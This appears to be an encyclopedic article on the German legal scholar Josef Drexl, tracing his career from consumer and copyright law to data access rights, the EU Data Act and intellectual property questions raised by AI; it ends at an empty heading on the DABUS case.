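# Josef Drexl: Career and Legal Scholarship, from Consumer Law to Data and AI

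## Education, professorships and the Max Planck directorship

Josef Drexl (born 1962) is a German legal scholar who works on intellectual property and competition law. Since 2002 he has been a director of what is now the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich. His early work dealt with copyright and consumer protection, and he has since moved towards the law of data and artificial intelligence.

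Much of Drexl's writing concerns the overlap between intellectual property (IP) law and competition law. IP rights are exclusive legal rights in intangible things. Copyright allows a novelist to forbid others to print her book, and a patent allows an inventor to forbid others to make or sell the invention. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, prohibits cartels, abuse of market power and harmful mergers. The two can conflict, for example, when a patent covers the only drug that works. Unlike a patent on one of several drugs, it can keep everyone else out of the market, and lawyers then have to ask what the owner may do with that power.

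German lawyers also use the term "unfair competition law" for the law against unfair trading practices such as misleading advertising. This law can apply even to a firm with no market power. In its research paper series, the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition treats unfair competition law and antitrust law as two branches of competition law.

### Munich, Geneva and Berkeley

Drexl comes from Fürstenfeldbruck, near Munich, and studied law in Munich and Geneva, according to the Max Planck Society's CV page, *Prof. Dr. Josef Drexl*. In 1988 he joined the chair of Wolfgang Fikentscher, a law professor in Munich. A chair at a German university includes assistants, who help the professor with teaching and research while writing their own theses. Drexl took his doctorate in Munich in 1990 with a thesis on international copyright.

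He spent the academic year 1992/93 at the University of California at Berkeley, where he earned a Master of Laws (LL.M.). The stay changed his plans for his next thesis. In the preface to *Die wirtschaftliche Selbstbestimmung des Verbrauchers*, Drexl (1998) recalls that he got to know the economic analysis of law there, which examines how legal rules affect people's incentives and costs. He worked with Robert Cooter, a scholar in that field, and became enthusiastic about it, but had second thoughts back in Germany. He had often tried to set himself apart from his teacher Fikentscher, especially after America, but criticism of his own positions led him back to views Fikentscher might have held.

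Drexl wrote his thesis on the economic self-determination of the consumer for his habilitation, the German postdoctoral qualification for a professorship, which candidates usually earn with a second major thesis after the doctorate. Fikentscher supervised it, and the second examiner was Gerhard Schricker, a director of the Max Planck institute for patent, copyright and competition law in Munich, whose library Drexl used to write it. The Munich law faculty accepted the thesis in late 1996 and awarded him the habilitation for civil law, commercial law, IP law, European law and comparative law. Six years later he became a director of the institute.

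### From Würzburg to the Max Planck Institute

In August 1997 Drexl took up a chair in Würzburg, where he taught civil law and European and international economic law. He returned to Munich in 2000 as a professor at Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität (LMU), where he taught much the same subjects. He held that chair until 2006, overlapping with his first four years at the institute. LMU has kept him on as an honorary professor, a title German universities give to teachers whose main post is elsewhere.

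The Max Planck Society, which runs the institute, is an independent non-governmental association for fundamental research, with more than 80 institutes across the natural sciences, life sciences, social sciences and humanities. A director of one of them is above all a senior researcher, who sets a research programme and leads the department that carries it out. The managing director runs the institute as a whole, and at Drexl's institute the directors take turns in that role for two years each.

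The institute has changed its name three times. When it began work on 1 March 1966, its name referred to foreign and international patent, copyright and competition law, and its lawyers compared the rules of different countries. In 2002, when Drexl arrived, it became the Max Planck Institute for Intellectual Property, Competition and Tax Law, and on 1 July of that year it gained a unit for accounting and taxes. In 2011, according to *The Institute* by the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, the tax scholars left to form their own institute with researchers in public finance. Drexl and Reto M. Hilty, also an IP lawyer, directed the other half, which became the Max Planck Institute for Intellectual Property and Competition Law.

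The institute expanded into economics in 2013, when Dietmar Harhoff set up a department for innovation and entrepreneurship research. It explained that law is only one of the things that steer innovation, and that economists can measure what a legal rule does in practice. When the institute adopted its present name in 2014, it accordingly dropped the word "law" and replaced the list of statutes its members studied with the activities those statutes regulate. Drexl's own department is still called Intellectual Property and Competition Law.

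Drexl has been managing director four times, in 2009/10, 2013/14, 2020/21 and 2024/25. The institute's notice *Rotational Change of Management of the Institute as of 1 January 2024* (2024) lists the first three terms and announces the fourth. The institute gained its economics department and its new name during the 2013/14 term. During the fourth term, it moved to a converted department store on Karlsplatz in central Munich, which it officially opened on 20 October 2025. The institute's *Newsletter #4 2025* (2025) records that Harhoff took over as managing director on 1 January 2026. This was the ordinary rotation, and Drexl remained a director.

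On 1 December 2025 the Max Planck Society began looking for three new directors for the institute. In its *Call for Nominations* (2025), the institute asked for scholars who would lead their own departments and help with its "ongoing re-orientation", ideally people who could connect law with economics or another relevant field. Hilty had already become director emeritus, and Drexl and Harhoff together signed the institute's newsletter that December, so three appointments would give the new directors a majority. Nominations closed on 15 January 2026, but they served only to identify candidates before the formal appointment procedure.

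No result is public so far. In late November 2026, the staff and institute news on the front page of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition went back to September and included no new director and no change in Drexl's position. His LMU München entry, *Prof. Dr. jur. Josef Drexl, LL.M*, still listed him as director in July 2026.

### Journals and books

Drexl edits two journals with Hilty. One, the *International Review of Intellectual Property and Competition Law* (IIC), dates from 1970. The institute publishes it in English and describes its aim as offering a European perspective to an international audience. IIC prints articles, opinions, case notes and book reviews. It also translates leading court decisions, many from countries whose case law foreign lawyers would otherwise rarely see. Drexl and Hilty were its editors in April 2025, the latest date for which the institute's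 list is available.

Drexl was an editor of *GRUR Int.*, now *GRUR International*, from 2012 to 2019. GRUR stands for *Gewerblicher Rechtsschutz und Urheberrecht*, roughly "industrial property and copyright", and is the name of both a German association of intellectual property lawyers and its family of journals. The main journal, also called GRUR, deals chiefly with German law. Its section for foreign and international law split off in 1952 and became known as *GRUR Int.* That journal switched from German to English in 2020, according to its catalogue entry at the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency. Oxford University Press became its main publisher, while the Munich firm C.H. Beck kept the printed edition for Germany, Austria and Switzerland.

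The monthly that came out of this, *GRUR International: Journal of European and International IP Law*, is under the academic responsibility of the institute. It particularly covers civil law countries such as Germany and France, where the law rests mainly on written codes and less on earlier judgments than it does in England. A network of correspondents reports on new law and court decisions around the world, and about 50 outside reviewers assess the articles. The GRUR association's *Information for authors* from February and the institute's *GRUR International* page from April 2026 both list Drexl and Hilty as editors-in-chief.

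The titles of two of Drexl's book series reflect changes at the institute. He and Hilty edited the *MPI Studies on Intellectual Property, Competition and Tax Law* from 2007. The series dropped "Tax" from its title in 2011, when the tax scholars left the institute. A new series, *Munich Studies on Innovation and Competition*, started with the publisher Springer in 2015, a year after the institute's latest renaming. Since 2003 Drexl has also edited a Munich series on European and international antitrust law with the Swiss publisher Stämpfli. Its first volume was his own collection *The Future of Transnational Antitrust*, on whether countries should move from comparing their competition laws to sharing one. In September 2025, the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's profile, *Prof. Dr. Josef Drexl*, listed both the Munich Studies and the antitrust series with a starting year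 and no end date.

The *Research Handbook on Intellectual Property and Competition Law* (2008) is a book of about 500 pages, with Drexl as sole editor. It covers the overlap of the two fields, which he also examined for WIPO in a comparative study of competition law and copyright. *Prof. Dr. Josef Drexl*, a faculty profile from the National Law University in Delhi, lists that overlap among his major research interests, along with the international aspects of both fields.

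### Learned societies and teaching

In 2003 the newly founded Academic Society for Competition Law (ASCOLA) elected Drexl as its first chair, and he served until 2013. ASCOLA is the worldwide association of academics who study competition law. It had over 600 members by the time it chose Rupprecht Podszun as president in 2023, according to Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf's *International Association of Competition Lawyers Elects Professor Podszun as President*. In 2011 Drexl, Podszun and the economist Wolfgang Kerber edited a book on how far economics should guide competition policy. Drexl has also been vice-president of the Association Internationale de Droit Économique, a French-speaking society for economic law, and joined the international advisory board of the American Antitrust Institute in 2009.

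The Munich Intellectual Property Law Center (MIPLC) opened on 17 March 2003, the same year as ASCOLA. The Max Planck Institute, the University of Augsburg, the Technical University of Munich and George Washington University run the centre, which offers an English-language master's course in IP and competition law. Schricker, the second examiner of Drexl's habilitation, had the original idea for the centre. The first class, which started that October, had 13 students from eight countries, and the class of 2022/23 had 29 from 15. According to MIPLC, Drexl was instrumental in drawing up the study and examination regulations. He now chairs the board that governs the centre.

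Drexl has been a member of the Bavarian Academy of Sciences in Munich, a learned society for all disciplines, since 2010. He gave the keynote lecture at its annual celebration in 2019, according to an academy press release.

Drexl was a visiting professor at Oxford in autumn 2001, at LUISS university in Rome in 2005/06 and at New York University in autumn 2007. For more than ten years he has also taught IP law in a master's programme on European law at the Université Paris 2 Panthéon-Assas. The National Law University in Delhi has made him an honorary professor, and he planned to work with colleagues there on how emerging economies might regulate their digital economies.

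## Early work: international copyright, software and the consumer's economic self-determination

Drexl's first two books deal with copyright. He wrote his doctoral thesis, *Entwicklungsmöglichkeiten des Urheberrechts im Rahmen des GATT* (1990), while governments were arguing over whether trade law should cover IP. GATT, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, was then the main treaty on world trade. WIPO administered many of the existing IP treaties, but it had no formal procedure for settling disputes and left enforcement to national legislation. Industrialised countries wanted more, according to *Geistige Eigentumsrechte im Nord-Süd-Konflikt*, an article on the dispute between rich and poor countries. Lawyers debated bringing IP under GATT at a symposium in July 1988, whose proceedings appeared as *GATT or WIPO?* (1989).

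The subtitle of the thesis, as listed by the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, names the principles of national treatment, most-favoured-nation treatment and maximum protection. Under national treatment, a country protects foreign authors as it protects its own. Under most-favoured-nation treatment, a country that grants an advantage to authors from one state must extend it to authors from all the other members. If the United States persuades a trading partner to protect American films for longer, German film-makers benefit too. Maximum protection would limit how much protection countries can give. It is less familiar because copyright treaties normally set minimum standards and leave countries free to exceed them. The negotiations produced the TRIPS agreement on trade-related IP rights, and Drexl wrote about its application in the European Community in *Nach "GATT und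 WIPO"* (1994).

His second book, *What is Protected in a Computer Program?* (1994), is a revision of his Berkeley master's thesis. Copyright protects the expression of an idea, but not the idea itself. According to the National Academies' *Global Dimensions of Intellectual Property Rights in Science and Technology* (1993), other programmers may use the same ideas in new software, or independently write a similar program, as long as they do not copy the expression. This distinction is hard to apply to software. Most readers can tell the plot of a novel from its wording, but it is less clear whether the order of the steps in a program that calculates taxes is an idea or an expression.

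Drexl starts from the premise that programs differ from other works because they are useful objects and are not meant to communicate something to a reader. He then compares how American and European lawyers decide whether a program is original enough for copyright, and how they separate idea from expression when a rival has allegedly copied it. American courts had redrawn the line between idea and expression in the early 1990s, just as European countries were adapting their laws to a new Community directive on software. He thought the American experience could help Europeans interpret the directive. He also covers decompilation, turning a finished program back into readable code.

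Software copyright already raised competition concerns. *Software Protection (Copyright and Patent Law)*, in the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law, points out that the first owner of a program could use broad rights over adaptations to block improvements by others. The United States nevertheless pressed for copyright in software through trade agreements, and TRIPS now protects programs as literary works.

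### The search for a theory of consumer law

Drexl's habilitation, published in 1998 as *Die wirtschaftliche Selbstbestimmung des Verbrauchers* ("The economic self-determination of the consumer"), is almost 700 pages long. In the introduction, Drexl recalls that German lawyers had argued over consumer protection since the 1970s, partly on ideological lines. One camp hoped that "social" consumer law would change the model of society behind the Civil Code, while the other saw itself as defending the market economy. The dispute had calmed by the 1990s, but legislators and judges kept adding rules for which nobody had developed a coherent theory.

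Drexl illustrates this with two lines of cases. In 1995 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, prohibited a clothing company from advertising with a picture of a duck covered in oil. The picture had nothing to do with clothes, and the judges thought it would create solidarity with the advertiser by stirring up feelings of pity and helplessness. Another panel of the same court had held penniless young adults to guarantees they had signed for their parents' debts under family pressure. Drexl asks whether the law credits people with a closer emotional bond to battered nature than to their own father. He admits that the question is almost cynical and the criticism behind it superficial, because the cases differ in many ways. But in both, judges have to decide how much reason and responsibility to expect of an ordinary person, and he wanted one answer for the whole of private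 law.

Drexl looked to economics for the basis of his position on consumer protection. He writes in the preface that such a position could not rest on feeling, since it concerned people who take part in markets. He even left out the comparison with other countries that readers would expect. He explains that lawyers who argue about consumer protection constantly rely on economic assumptions but rarely discuss them. His work with Cooter had given him the tools to do so, and he devoted a chapter to his later doubts about those tools. He shortened the rest of the economic part to make it easier for lawyers to read, but left this critique almost whole.

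Drexl dedicated the book to Fikentscher, who belonged to a different tradition from Cooter. The two nevertheless shared a Max Planck Research Prize in 1994 for their work on Native American tribal law.

### Authority to decide

German contract law starts from private autonomy, the power of people to arrange their own legal affairs by agreement. On a formal view, a judge checks that both parties had the legal capacity to contract, which adults normally have, and then holds them to what they signed. Drexl thinks this check is not enough. In his view, people have the power to contract because they can use it to determine their own affairs through the market, and the power has no value apart from that. Economic self-determination therefore includes a real chance to choose one's own aims and means, as well as freedom from other people's coercion. He also calls it an authority to decide (*Entscheidungszuständigkeit*).

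The word "economic" describes only the means. A shopper who pays more for coffee so that the growers earn more is using the market for a social aim, and this is as much economic self-determination as looking for the lowest price. Drexl argues that limiting the aims also limits the self-determination. He had also noticed that environmental arguments were becoming more important in advertising and in what people bought.

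Sellers and small traders also take part in markets, so economic self-determination cannot be a privilege of consumers. Drexl therefore accepts that consumer law is part of general private law, not an independent field. The problems of consumer law show that general private law should have been protecting economic self-determination all along.

Drexl denies that anyone has an enforceable private right to actual self-determination. Whether people really determine their own affairs depends on economic conditions. If contracts were valid only when people did so, judges would have to test every contract against economic theory and nobody could rely on a signature. Drexl is arguing against Manfred Wolf, who in 1970 had made economic freedom of decision a condition of a valid declaration. Fikentscher had criticised Wolf's idea as an "economic capacity to contract", and Drexl agrees that the phrase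 contradicts itself, because capacity depends on the person and economic conditions depend on the market.

### Normative efficiency and the constitution

Economists call an outcome Pareto efficient if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Under the looser Kaldor-Hicks test, it is enough that the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do. Some scholars in the economic analysis of law judge legal rules by their efficiency alone. Drexl objects to treating economic efficiency as the only standard and to assuming that people act rationally and selfishly. He proposes "normative efficiency" as an alternative. Under this approach, a lawyer can still ask whether a rule achieves its purpose, but the purpose comes from the law, and here it is to let people decide for themselves.

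As an example, Drexl discusses an American antitrust case under the heading "self-determination instead of efficiency". Kodak had limited independent repair firms' access to spare parts for its copiers, which pushed owners towards Kodak's own service. Kodak's defence was that it faced competition from other copier makers, so customers who expected expensive repairs would buy another brand. The US Supreme Court refused in 1992 to assume this, because buyers may not know the later costs and may find it expensive to switch once they own the machine. Economists can argue about whether such a practice lowers overall welfare, but the owner loses a choice either way.

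Drexl sees economic theory as a possible source of insight for lawyers, but he thinks they should use it to frame general rules, not to judge individual contracts. He discusses information economics, which deals with markets where one side knows more than the other, and research on the limits of human rationality.

Drexl finds the legal basis for his aim in the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, and argues for a basic consumer right to economic self-determination. This is compatible with his denial of a private right because basic rights bind the state above all. Legislators and judges may have to provide suitable rules, but this doesn't give every disappointed buyer a claim against the seller.

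### Constitutive and compensatory rules

Drexl divides the rules that protect consumers into two groups. "Constitutive" rules make self-determination in a market possible. They guarantee formal private autonomy and free competition, which depend on each other. Freedom to choose a contract means little when there is only one supplier, and suppliers cannot compete for customers who are not free to choose.

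"Compensatory" rules are for situations where both are in place but people still have no real chance to decide for themselves. A customer who opens her front door to a salesman, unlike one in a shop, hasn't chosen the time and can't compare prices elsewhere. German law therefore let people withdraw from such contracts, and Drexl explains this as protection against being caught off guard. This can happen to anyone, so the reason for protection is the situation rather than a weakness of the person. Standard terms are another example. Shoppers compare prices but rarely the small print, so firms have little reason to compete over it, and German judges may review it.

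The situation has to be typical, and the legislature or the courts have to describe it in general terms. Drexl insists on this because he wants people to remain responsible for their decisions. He also applies proportionality to the remedies. A duty to inform or a cooling-off period leaves the terms of the contract to the parties, whereas a judge who strikes down a term replaces their decision. He takes the European treaties' call for a "high level" of consumer protection to mean the best level, not the highest possible one.

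### A daughter's guarantee

A relative who guarantees a debt promises to pay it if the borrower does not. Such guarantees are difficult to fit into a theory of consumer protection, because the guarantor consumes nothing. To include guarantors, Drexl rejects definitions of the consumer based on consumption alone.

The leading case began in 1982, when an estate agent asked a savings bank to double his credit limit to 100,000 marks. The bank wanted security, and his daughter, aged 21, signed a printed guarantee for that sum plus additional obligations. She had no assets and no vocational training, and earned 1,150 marks a month in a fish factory. Babusiaux (2019) reproduces the facts in English in *Comparative Private Law*. In that account, the bank's employee said, "It doesn't mean you're entering into any big obligation," and added that he only needed it for his records. The father later became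 a shipowner, with more money from the bank. In 1986 the bank called in loans of about 2.4 million marks and sought payment from the daughter. By January 1992 her debt had grown to 160,000 marks, and she was a single mother on social assistance.

The Federal Court of Justice took a purely formal view in 1989 and found for the bank. The judges reasoned that any adult knows a guarantee is risky, and that freedom of contract includes the freedom to take on debts one can pay only with great luck. They defended the employee's remark because the father's credit had been good at the time. Courts used the same reasoning against a housewife with two children and no income who had guaranteed her husband's loan. According to Babusiaux, the regional court said that she might find work one day, and that her husband could look after the children if he lost his job.

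Both women complained to the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht), which lists its order of 19 October 1993 as "Substantive review of surety agreements concluded between banks and indigent relatives". The Court required civil judges, under certain conditions, to protect freedom of contract in substance and not just in form, and quashed the judgment against the daughter. Drexl was in the middle of his thesis, and the decision drew him into the debate about basic rights in private law. Wolfgang Zöllner, who defended the autonomy of private law, attacked the idea that basic rights should influence it. His objection also counts against the constitutional part of Drexl's theory, but the Court continued to apply basic rights to private law. In February 2001 it struck down a marital agreement on constitutional grounds, as *Federal Constitutional Court Affirms Horizontal Effect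 of Constitutional Rights in Private Law* (2001) reports.

Drexl analyses family guarantees in terms of competition as well as contract. Banks were demanding guarantees with an economic value close to zero, and borrowers accepted this although many other banks were competing for their business. As possible remedies, he first considers whether the bank should have explained the risk or the guarantor should have had more time to think. Only then does he turn to the rule that contracts against good morals are void. The size of the debt can count for either side, because people may think harder before a grave decision, but a mistake will also hurt them far more. If the pressure came from the guarantor's father, holding the bank responsible for it still has to be justified.

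When the daughter's case returned to the Federal Court of Justice in 1994, the court now held the guarantee void. A crushing debt was still not enough by itself to void a guarantee, but the father had broken his legal duty of consideration towards his child, and the bank had been at least grossly negligent in ignoring this. The bank's employee had also played down the risk, and nobody had told the daughter that the printed form covered all the bank's claims against her father, including a building loan that then stood at about 2.5 million marks.

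Part of this reasoning suits Drexl's approach well, because the Federal Court of Justice described a typical situation: a parent asks a young adult to guarantee a sum far beyond her means, for a loan in which she has no interest of her own. But the judges also relied on her inexperience, which is a fact about the person. Drexl's line between situation and person is clear in doorstep selling but much harder to draw within a family.

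### Information models, "social" models and later work

In what Drexl calls the information model, consumers can look after themselves if markets work and they know what they are buying. Under this model, the daughter would be bound once the bank had clearly warned her. A warning would probably not have been enough, because young adults who get on well with their parents tend to sign out of loyalty, as the Federal Court of Justice recognised. Drexl includes information among his remedies but also proposes others.

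Supporters of "social" models start from inequality between groups. In the 1970s, Norbert Reich proposed splitting private law into separate bodies of law for businesses, consumers and citizens. Drexl expected a similar upheaval when the European Commission wanted judges to review all consumer contracts for unfairness. After resistance, notably from Germany, the final directive covered only terms that the parties had not individually negotiated. Drexl opposes splitting private law because he wants a single body of law with a single picture of the human being. He also has to answer the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who argued that manufacturers manage the wants of their customers. If Galbraith is right, more competition will not give people much control over their own decisions, and Drexl's constitutive rules lose some of their force.

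In 2002 Germany moved its statutes on doorstep sales, consumer credit and standard terms into the Civil Code. Drexl returned to the relationship between consumer law, general private law and commercial law in his chapter *Verbraucherrecht – Allgemeines Privatrecht – Handelsrecht* (2002). The reform formally put consumer law where he thought it belonged, but many of the rules still apply only to consumers, and the theoretical problem of reconciling consumer contract law with the rest of private law remained. Kathleen Sedlmeier took up this problem in *Rechtsgeschäftliche Selbstbestimmung im Verbrauchervertrag* (2012) and, like Drexl, based her answer on self-determination.

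## The turn from copyright and competition law to data and AI

Drexl had long studied conflicts between IP and competition law, which usually begin with an exclusive right. In the 1980s, for example, broadcasters in Ireland and Britain held copyright in their weekly programme listings, and each sold its own guide. When the publisher Magill brought out one guide to all the channels, they used their copyright to stop it. The European Court of Justice found in 1995 that they had abused a dominant position, because viewers wanted such a guide and the broadcasters did not offer one. They kept their copyright but had to license the listings. From 2016 Drexl turned to digital markets, where firms often control information that others need without holding copyright in it.

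### Online news

Drexl first published his essay on online news as an institute research paper in 2016. In the printed version, *Economic Efficiency vs. Democracy* (2019), he criticises the Chicago School, a tradition in antitrust that judges markets by how efficiently they satisfy consumers' preferences. By that test, a social network does well if it shows people the stories they most want to click on, even if the stories are false.

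Drexl thinks the test is too narrow for firms that supply political news. He cites research suggesting that social platforms favour false reports and conspiracy theories within closed communities, and he thinks populists exploited the platforms' algorithms in the Brexit referendum and in American presidential elections. He takes his own standard from constitutional law, under which media markets should also provide correct information and a diversity of opinion, because voters need both. He uses principles of competition law to look for suitable rules where that field meets media law.

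Others doubt that competition law can help. Hurwitz (2017), replying to a different author, pointed out that Facebook, Twitter and Google all supply news, so there is no lack of competition for information. This is less of a problem for Drexl, who objects to what the platforms compete for, not to how many there are. But it suggests that much of the remedy would have to come from media law. Using competition law for political ends also carries a risk. According to Chillin'Competition's *Law and technocracy to protect democracy* (2025), enforcers who want to protect democracy must not abandon law and expertise for expediency.

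### The proposal for a data producer's right

Connected devices such as cars, tractors and fitness bands constantly record data, and the manufacturer usually decides who can read it. In its Digital Single Market Strategy of 2015, the European Commission mentioned ownership of data and rights to use it. In *A legal framework for a data economy*, Herbert Zech considered what such rights might involve. In January 2017 the Commission raised the idea of a "data producer's right", which would give the owner or long-term user of a device an exclusive right in the non-personal data it generates.

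The best argument for this right is that it would reduce lock-in. A farmer who buys a connected tractor may find that only the manufacturer's software can read its data, and she may then have to buy her other machines and data services from the same firm. She can hardly negotiate a better contract, since the manufacturer writes it. If she had a right in the data, she could license the data to a rival service and combine machines from different makers. To address the worry that the right would lock up information, supporters proposed limiting it to raw data, meaning the encoded signs themselves, and leaving everyone free to use the facts the signs convey.

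Drexl had joined the debate before the Commission made its proposal. In *Designing Competitive Markets for Industrial Data* (2017), released online in 2016 to assist the Commission, he examined both ownership and access from the standpoint of competition. In joint statements issued in 2016 and 2017, the institute argued that new rights in data were neither justified nor necessary (Drexl, Hilty et al., 2020, *Comments of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition*). In *On the Future EU Legal Framework for the Digital Economy* (2017), Drexl offered what he called a "competition-based response" to the debate.

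Drexl made his case at greatest length in *Data Access and Control in the Era of Connected Devices* (2018), a 168-page study for BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation. He notes in it that he signed the contract with BEUC personally and that the opinions are his own and not the institute's.

### Why Drexl prefers access

Drexl first distinguishes owning data from holding it. A manufacturer that stores a tractor's data on its own server can charge for access or refuse it without any property right. Asking who owns the data therefore skips the earlier question of whether anyone should own it. The value of data does not settle that question, because data is non-rival. One person's use leaves just as much for everyone else, so society normally gains most if everyone can use it. Drexl concludes that free access should be the default and that an exclusive right needs a special justification.

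Patents are justified because without them firms might invest too little in inventions. Drexl sees no comparable shortage in the data economy, where competition already pushes firms to build connected devices and collect vast amounts of data. Patents also expire, cover only inventions of a certain quality and require inventors to disclose their inventions. Nobody had worked out similar requirements for data. The economist Wolfgang Kerber (2017) also saw no need for a new IP right in non-personal data and warned that it might do serious harm.

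Drexl accepts the Commission's diagnosis of lock-in, but he thinks its remedy would go both too far and not far enough. A company that wanted the manufacturer's combined data on thousands of tractors would have to clear the rights of thousands of farmers. Yet the manufacturer could use the contract of sale to make each farmer transfer the right for free or, if the law prevented this, raise the price of the tractor. In Drexl's view, bargaining power and competition decide who profits from data, regardless of who owns it.

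He also rejects limiting protection to raw data, because anyone who wants to find facts in a dataset has to process the raw data first and would need permission to do so. It can also be hard to tell who produced the data. A self-driving car, for example, combines its own readings with outside data and analyses them in several steps, so many people could claim rights in the result.

Drexl therefore proposes data access rights that people cannot waive, so manufacturers could not remove them by contract. Anyone with a legitimate interest in the data would have a claim against whoever holds it. He prefers rules for particular sectors but also sees benefits in a general access right. He wants access to take precedence over the EU's database right, which protects investment in databases and is more likely to belong to the manufacturer than to the user. He argues that manufacturers would still recover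 their investment through the price of the device. If so, buyers may bear some of the cost of access, although nobody would have to clear rights.

Drexl judges all such proposals by four aims: competitive markets, innovation, consumer interests (above all privacy) and other public interests, such as road safety and a functioning democracy. He thinks supporters of ownership are wrong to consider only the market for data and ignore privacy and the free flow of information. He also rejects justice alone as a reason for a new right, because a right that only changed who gets the money would add costs without making the market work better.

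### Personal and non-personal data

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people in the EU can already obtain their personal data and take it to another provider. Drexl reads this right broadly, to cover data that a device observes about its user and to allow transfers in real time. The right still excludes conclusions that a firm draws from the data, and it does not require the firm to make its systems compatible with anyone else's.

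Drexl (2019), in *Legal Challenges of the Changing Role of Personal and Non-Personal Data*, argues for extending portability and access rules, as well as consumer contract law, to non-personal data. He opposes giving people ownership of "their" data but thinks they should have access to more of it. A practical reason is that the GDPR defines personal data so broadly that nobody can clearly separate it from non-personal data. For example, a record of when a tractor's engine was running seems to be about the machine, but it becomes personal data once someone links it to the employee who drove it. Removing names may not make data non-personal, since analysts can often still identify the people.

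An access right limited to either personal or non-personal data would give firms a reason to dispute how data is classified. According to *Towards a Holistic Regulatory Approach for the European Data Economy*, firms might exploit the two competing sets of rules when a dataset contains both kinds. Drexl proposes an access right that covers both and leaves the GDPR in place. Anyone else the data concerns would keep all their data protection rights.

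By 2019 the general discussion had shifted towards access and sharing, as Kerber (2019), in *Data-sharing in IoT ecosystems and competition law*, noted.

### A car owner and an independent garage

Suppose a car reports a fault and its owner wants an independent garage to repair it, but the diagnostic data goes to the manufacturer's server and the manufacturer refuses to release it. This is similar to the Kodak case that Drexl discussed in his habilitation, with data in place of spare parts. According to *Access to Data in Connected Cars and the Recent Reform* (Kerber and Gill 2019), carmakers have long tried to hold back independent repairers because servicing through their own networks is very profitable.

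A data producer's right would let the car's owner permit the garage to use the data. But an IP right usually doesn't entitle its holder to a copy, and the only copy is on the manufacturer's server. The owner may also have transferred the right when she bought the car.

Under competition law, the garage could accuse the manufacturer of abusing a dominant position. It would first have to prove dominance, which Drexl considers extremely difficult in data-related markets. According to *Access to In-Vehicle Data by Third-Party Service Providers*, it would also have to show that it cannot provide its service without the data, and that by refusing access, the manufacturer could monopolise the repair market. The car owner is not a competitor, so she would generally have no claim of her own. Drexl also doubts that competition authorities and courts could deal with a problem that affects so many devices.

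In *Connected Devices*, Drexl (2021) suggests treating a manufacturer's refusal to share a car's data as an unfair trading practice towards the user. The owner would then have a right of access under unfair competition law, without having to prove market power, and could use it to bring in a garage. This fits Drexl's earlier idea of economic self-determination, since the owner would decide who repairs her car. The manufacturer could reply that it never promised her the data, so the legislature would have to state clearly that withholding it is unfair. Drexl meant this right to supplement competition law, contract law and sector-specific rules.

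Cars already have a special rule, a 2018 EU regulation that obliges manufacturers to give all workshops access to the vehicle's data stream through the diagnostic port, where mechanics plug in a reader. In 2023 the Court of Justice decided a test case on this in favour of the repair chains Carglass and A.T.U, according to *Vehicle manufacturers may not restrict access to the vehicle data stream* (2023), an account by Osborne Clarke, the law firm that represented them. The dispute continues over details, and Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, sees tension between the ruling and a technical standard that provides for registration and extensive security measures.

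### The Data Act

The EU Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives the car owner the right to get the data her car generates from the manufacturer, or have it sent to the garage, free of charge. The manufacturer may charge the garage reasonable compensation. Contract terms that take this right away do not bind her. Connected products placed on the market after 12 September 2026 must also, where feasible, let users read the data directly. The Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) welcomed this design duty in principle, but opposed paying consumers for their data because it might create false incentives for people on low incomes. The Commission proposed amendments to the Act in November 2025 but kept the basic access right.

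The Act has much in common with Drexl's 2018 study. It gives users access instead of a new property right, covers both personal and non-personal data, and prevents manufacturers from using the database right to block access. But the legislature put the access right in a separate regulation rather than in unfair competition law, where Drexl had suggested placing it in 2021. The Act also requires manufacturers to have a contract with the user before using non-personal data from the device, which gives users some of the control an owner would have. The similarities alone do not show that Drexl influenced the Act, since Kerber and others had also argued against data ownership.

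Drexl has since turned to how the new rules fit with older ones. According to the abstract from the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, he argues in a 2024 chapter that legislators should coordinate data law with IP law and be guided by its principles when designing rights in data.

### From data to machine learning

Data is also needed for machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs find patterns in examples instead of following rules written by people. In 2020 Drexl and colleagues told WIPO that their research on the digital economy had begun with rights in data and access to it, then moved to AI and IP. They saw no need for new exclusive rights in data for AI either, and thought sector-specific access rights might do more for innovation.

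The group had first studied how the technology works by reading the technical literature, interviewing practitioners and holding a workshop with AI researchers in June 2019. *Technical Aspects of Artificial Intelligence* (Drexl, Hilty and colleagues, 2019), the resulting 15-page paper, has 14 authors and is written as questions and answers. It was meant to clear up technical points that often confused lawyers, and the group used it as a basis for its later legal work.

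That work led to a joint statement in April 2021, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property Law*, by Drexl, Hilty and colleagues. It covers AI from its inputs through the learning process to its outputs. Their 26 points include firm findings, conclusions they call only likely, and questions for further research.

The inputs are mainly training data. Collections of this data rarely qualify for copyright because people select the data for technical rather than creative reasons. The database right may apply, but its limits are unclear. For example, when a company pays people to label thousands of pictures, they may be checking existing data, which counts towards protection, or creating new data, which does not. The group considered the exceptions in EU copyright law too inflexible for AI development. It also warned that firms could use trade secrets law to prevent data analysis that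 copyright law allows. If later innovators need protected data, courts should be more reluctant to forbid its use.

A trained model consists largely of weights, which are numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. The group thought that patents should cover algorithms and models only within a specific technical application, so that others can use the basic building blocks. It also doubted that a model is a "computer program" under the EU's software directive, whose first version Drexl had discussed in his 1994 book. The group saw no gap in protection, because developers can rely on trade secrets, contracts and technical barriers.

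The group was equally sceptical about a new right in AI output. If a person uses AI as a tool, copyright depends on how much that person contributed creatively. If AI produces something alone, there is no human creator to reward, and supporters of a new right would have to show that the market fails without it. Drexl had made the same demand of those who wanted data ownership. The group would have preferred to abolish the database right. It lasts 15 years, and they feared that an AI system that kept updating its data could renew the protection for ever.

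### DABUS and the Australian courts

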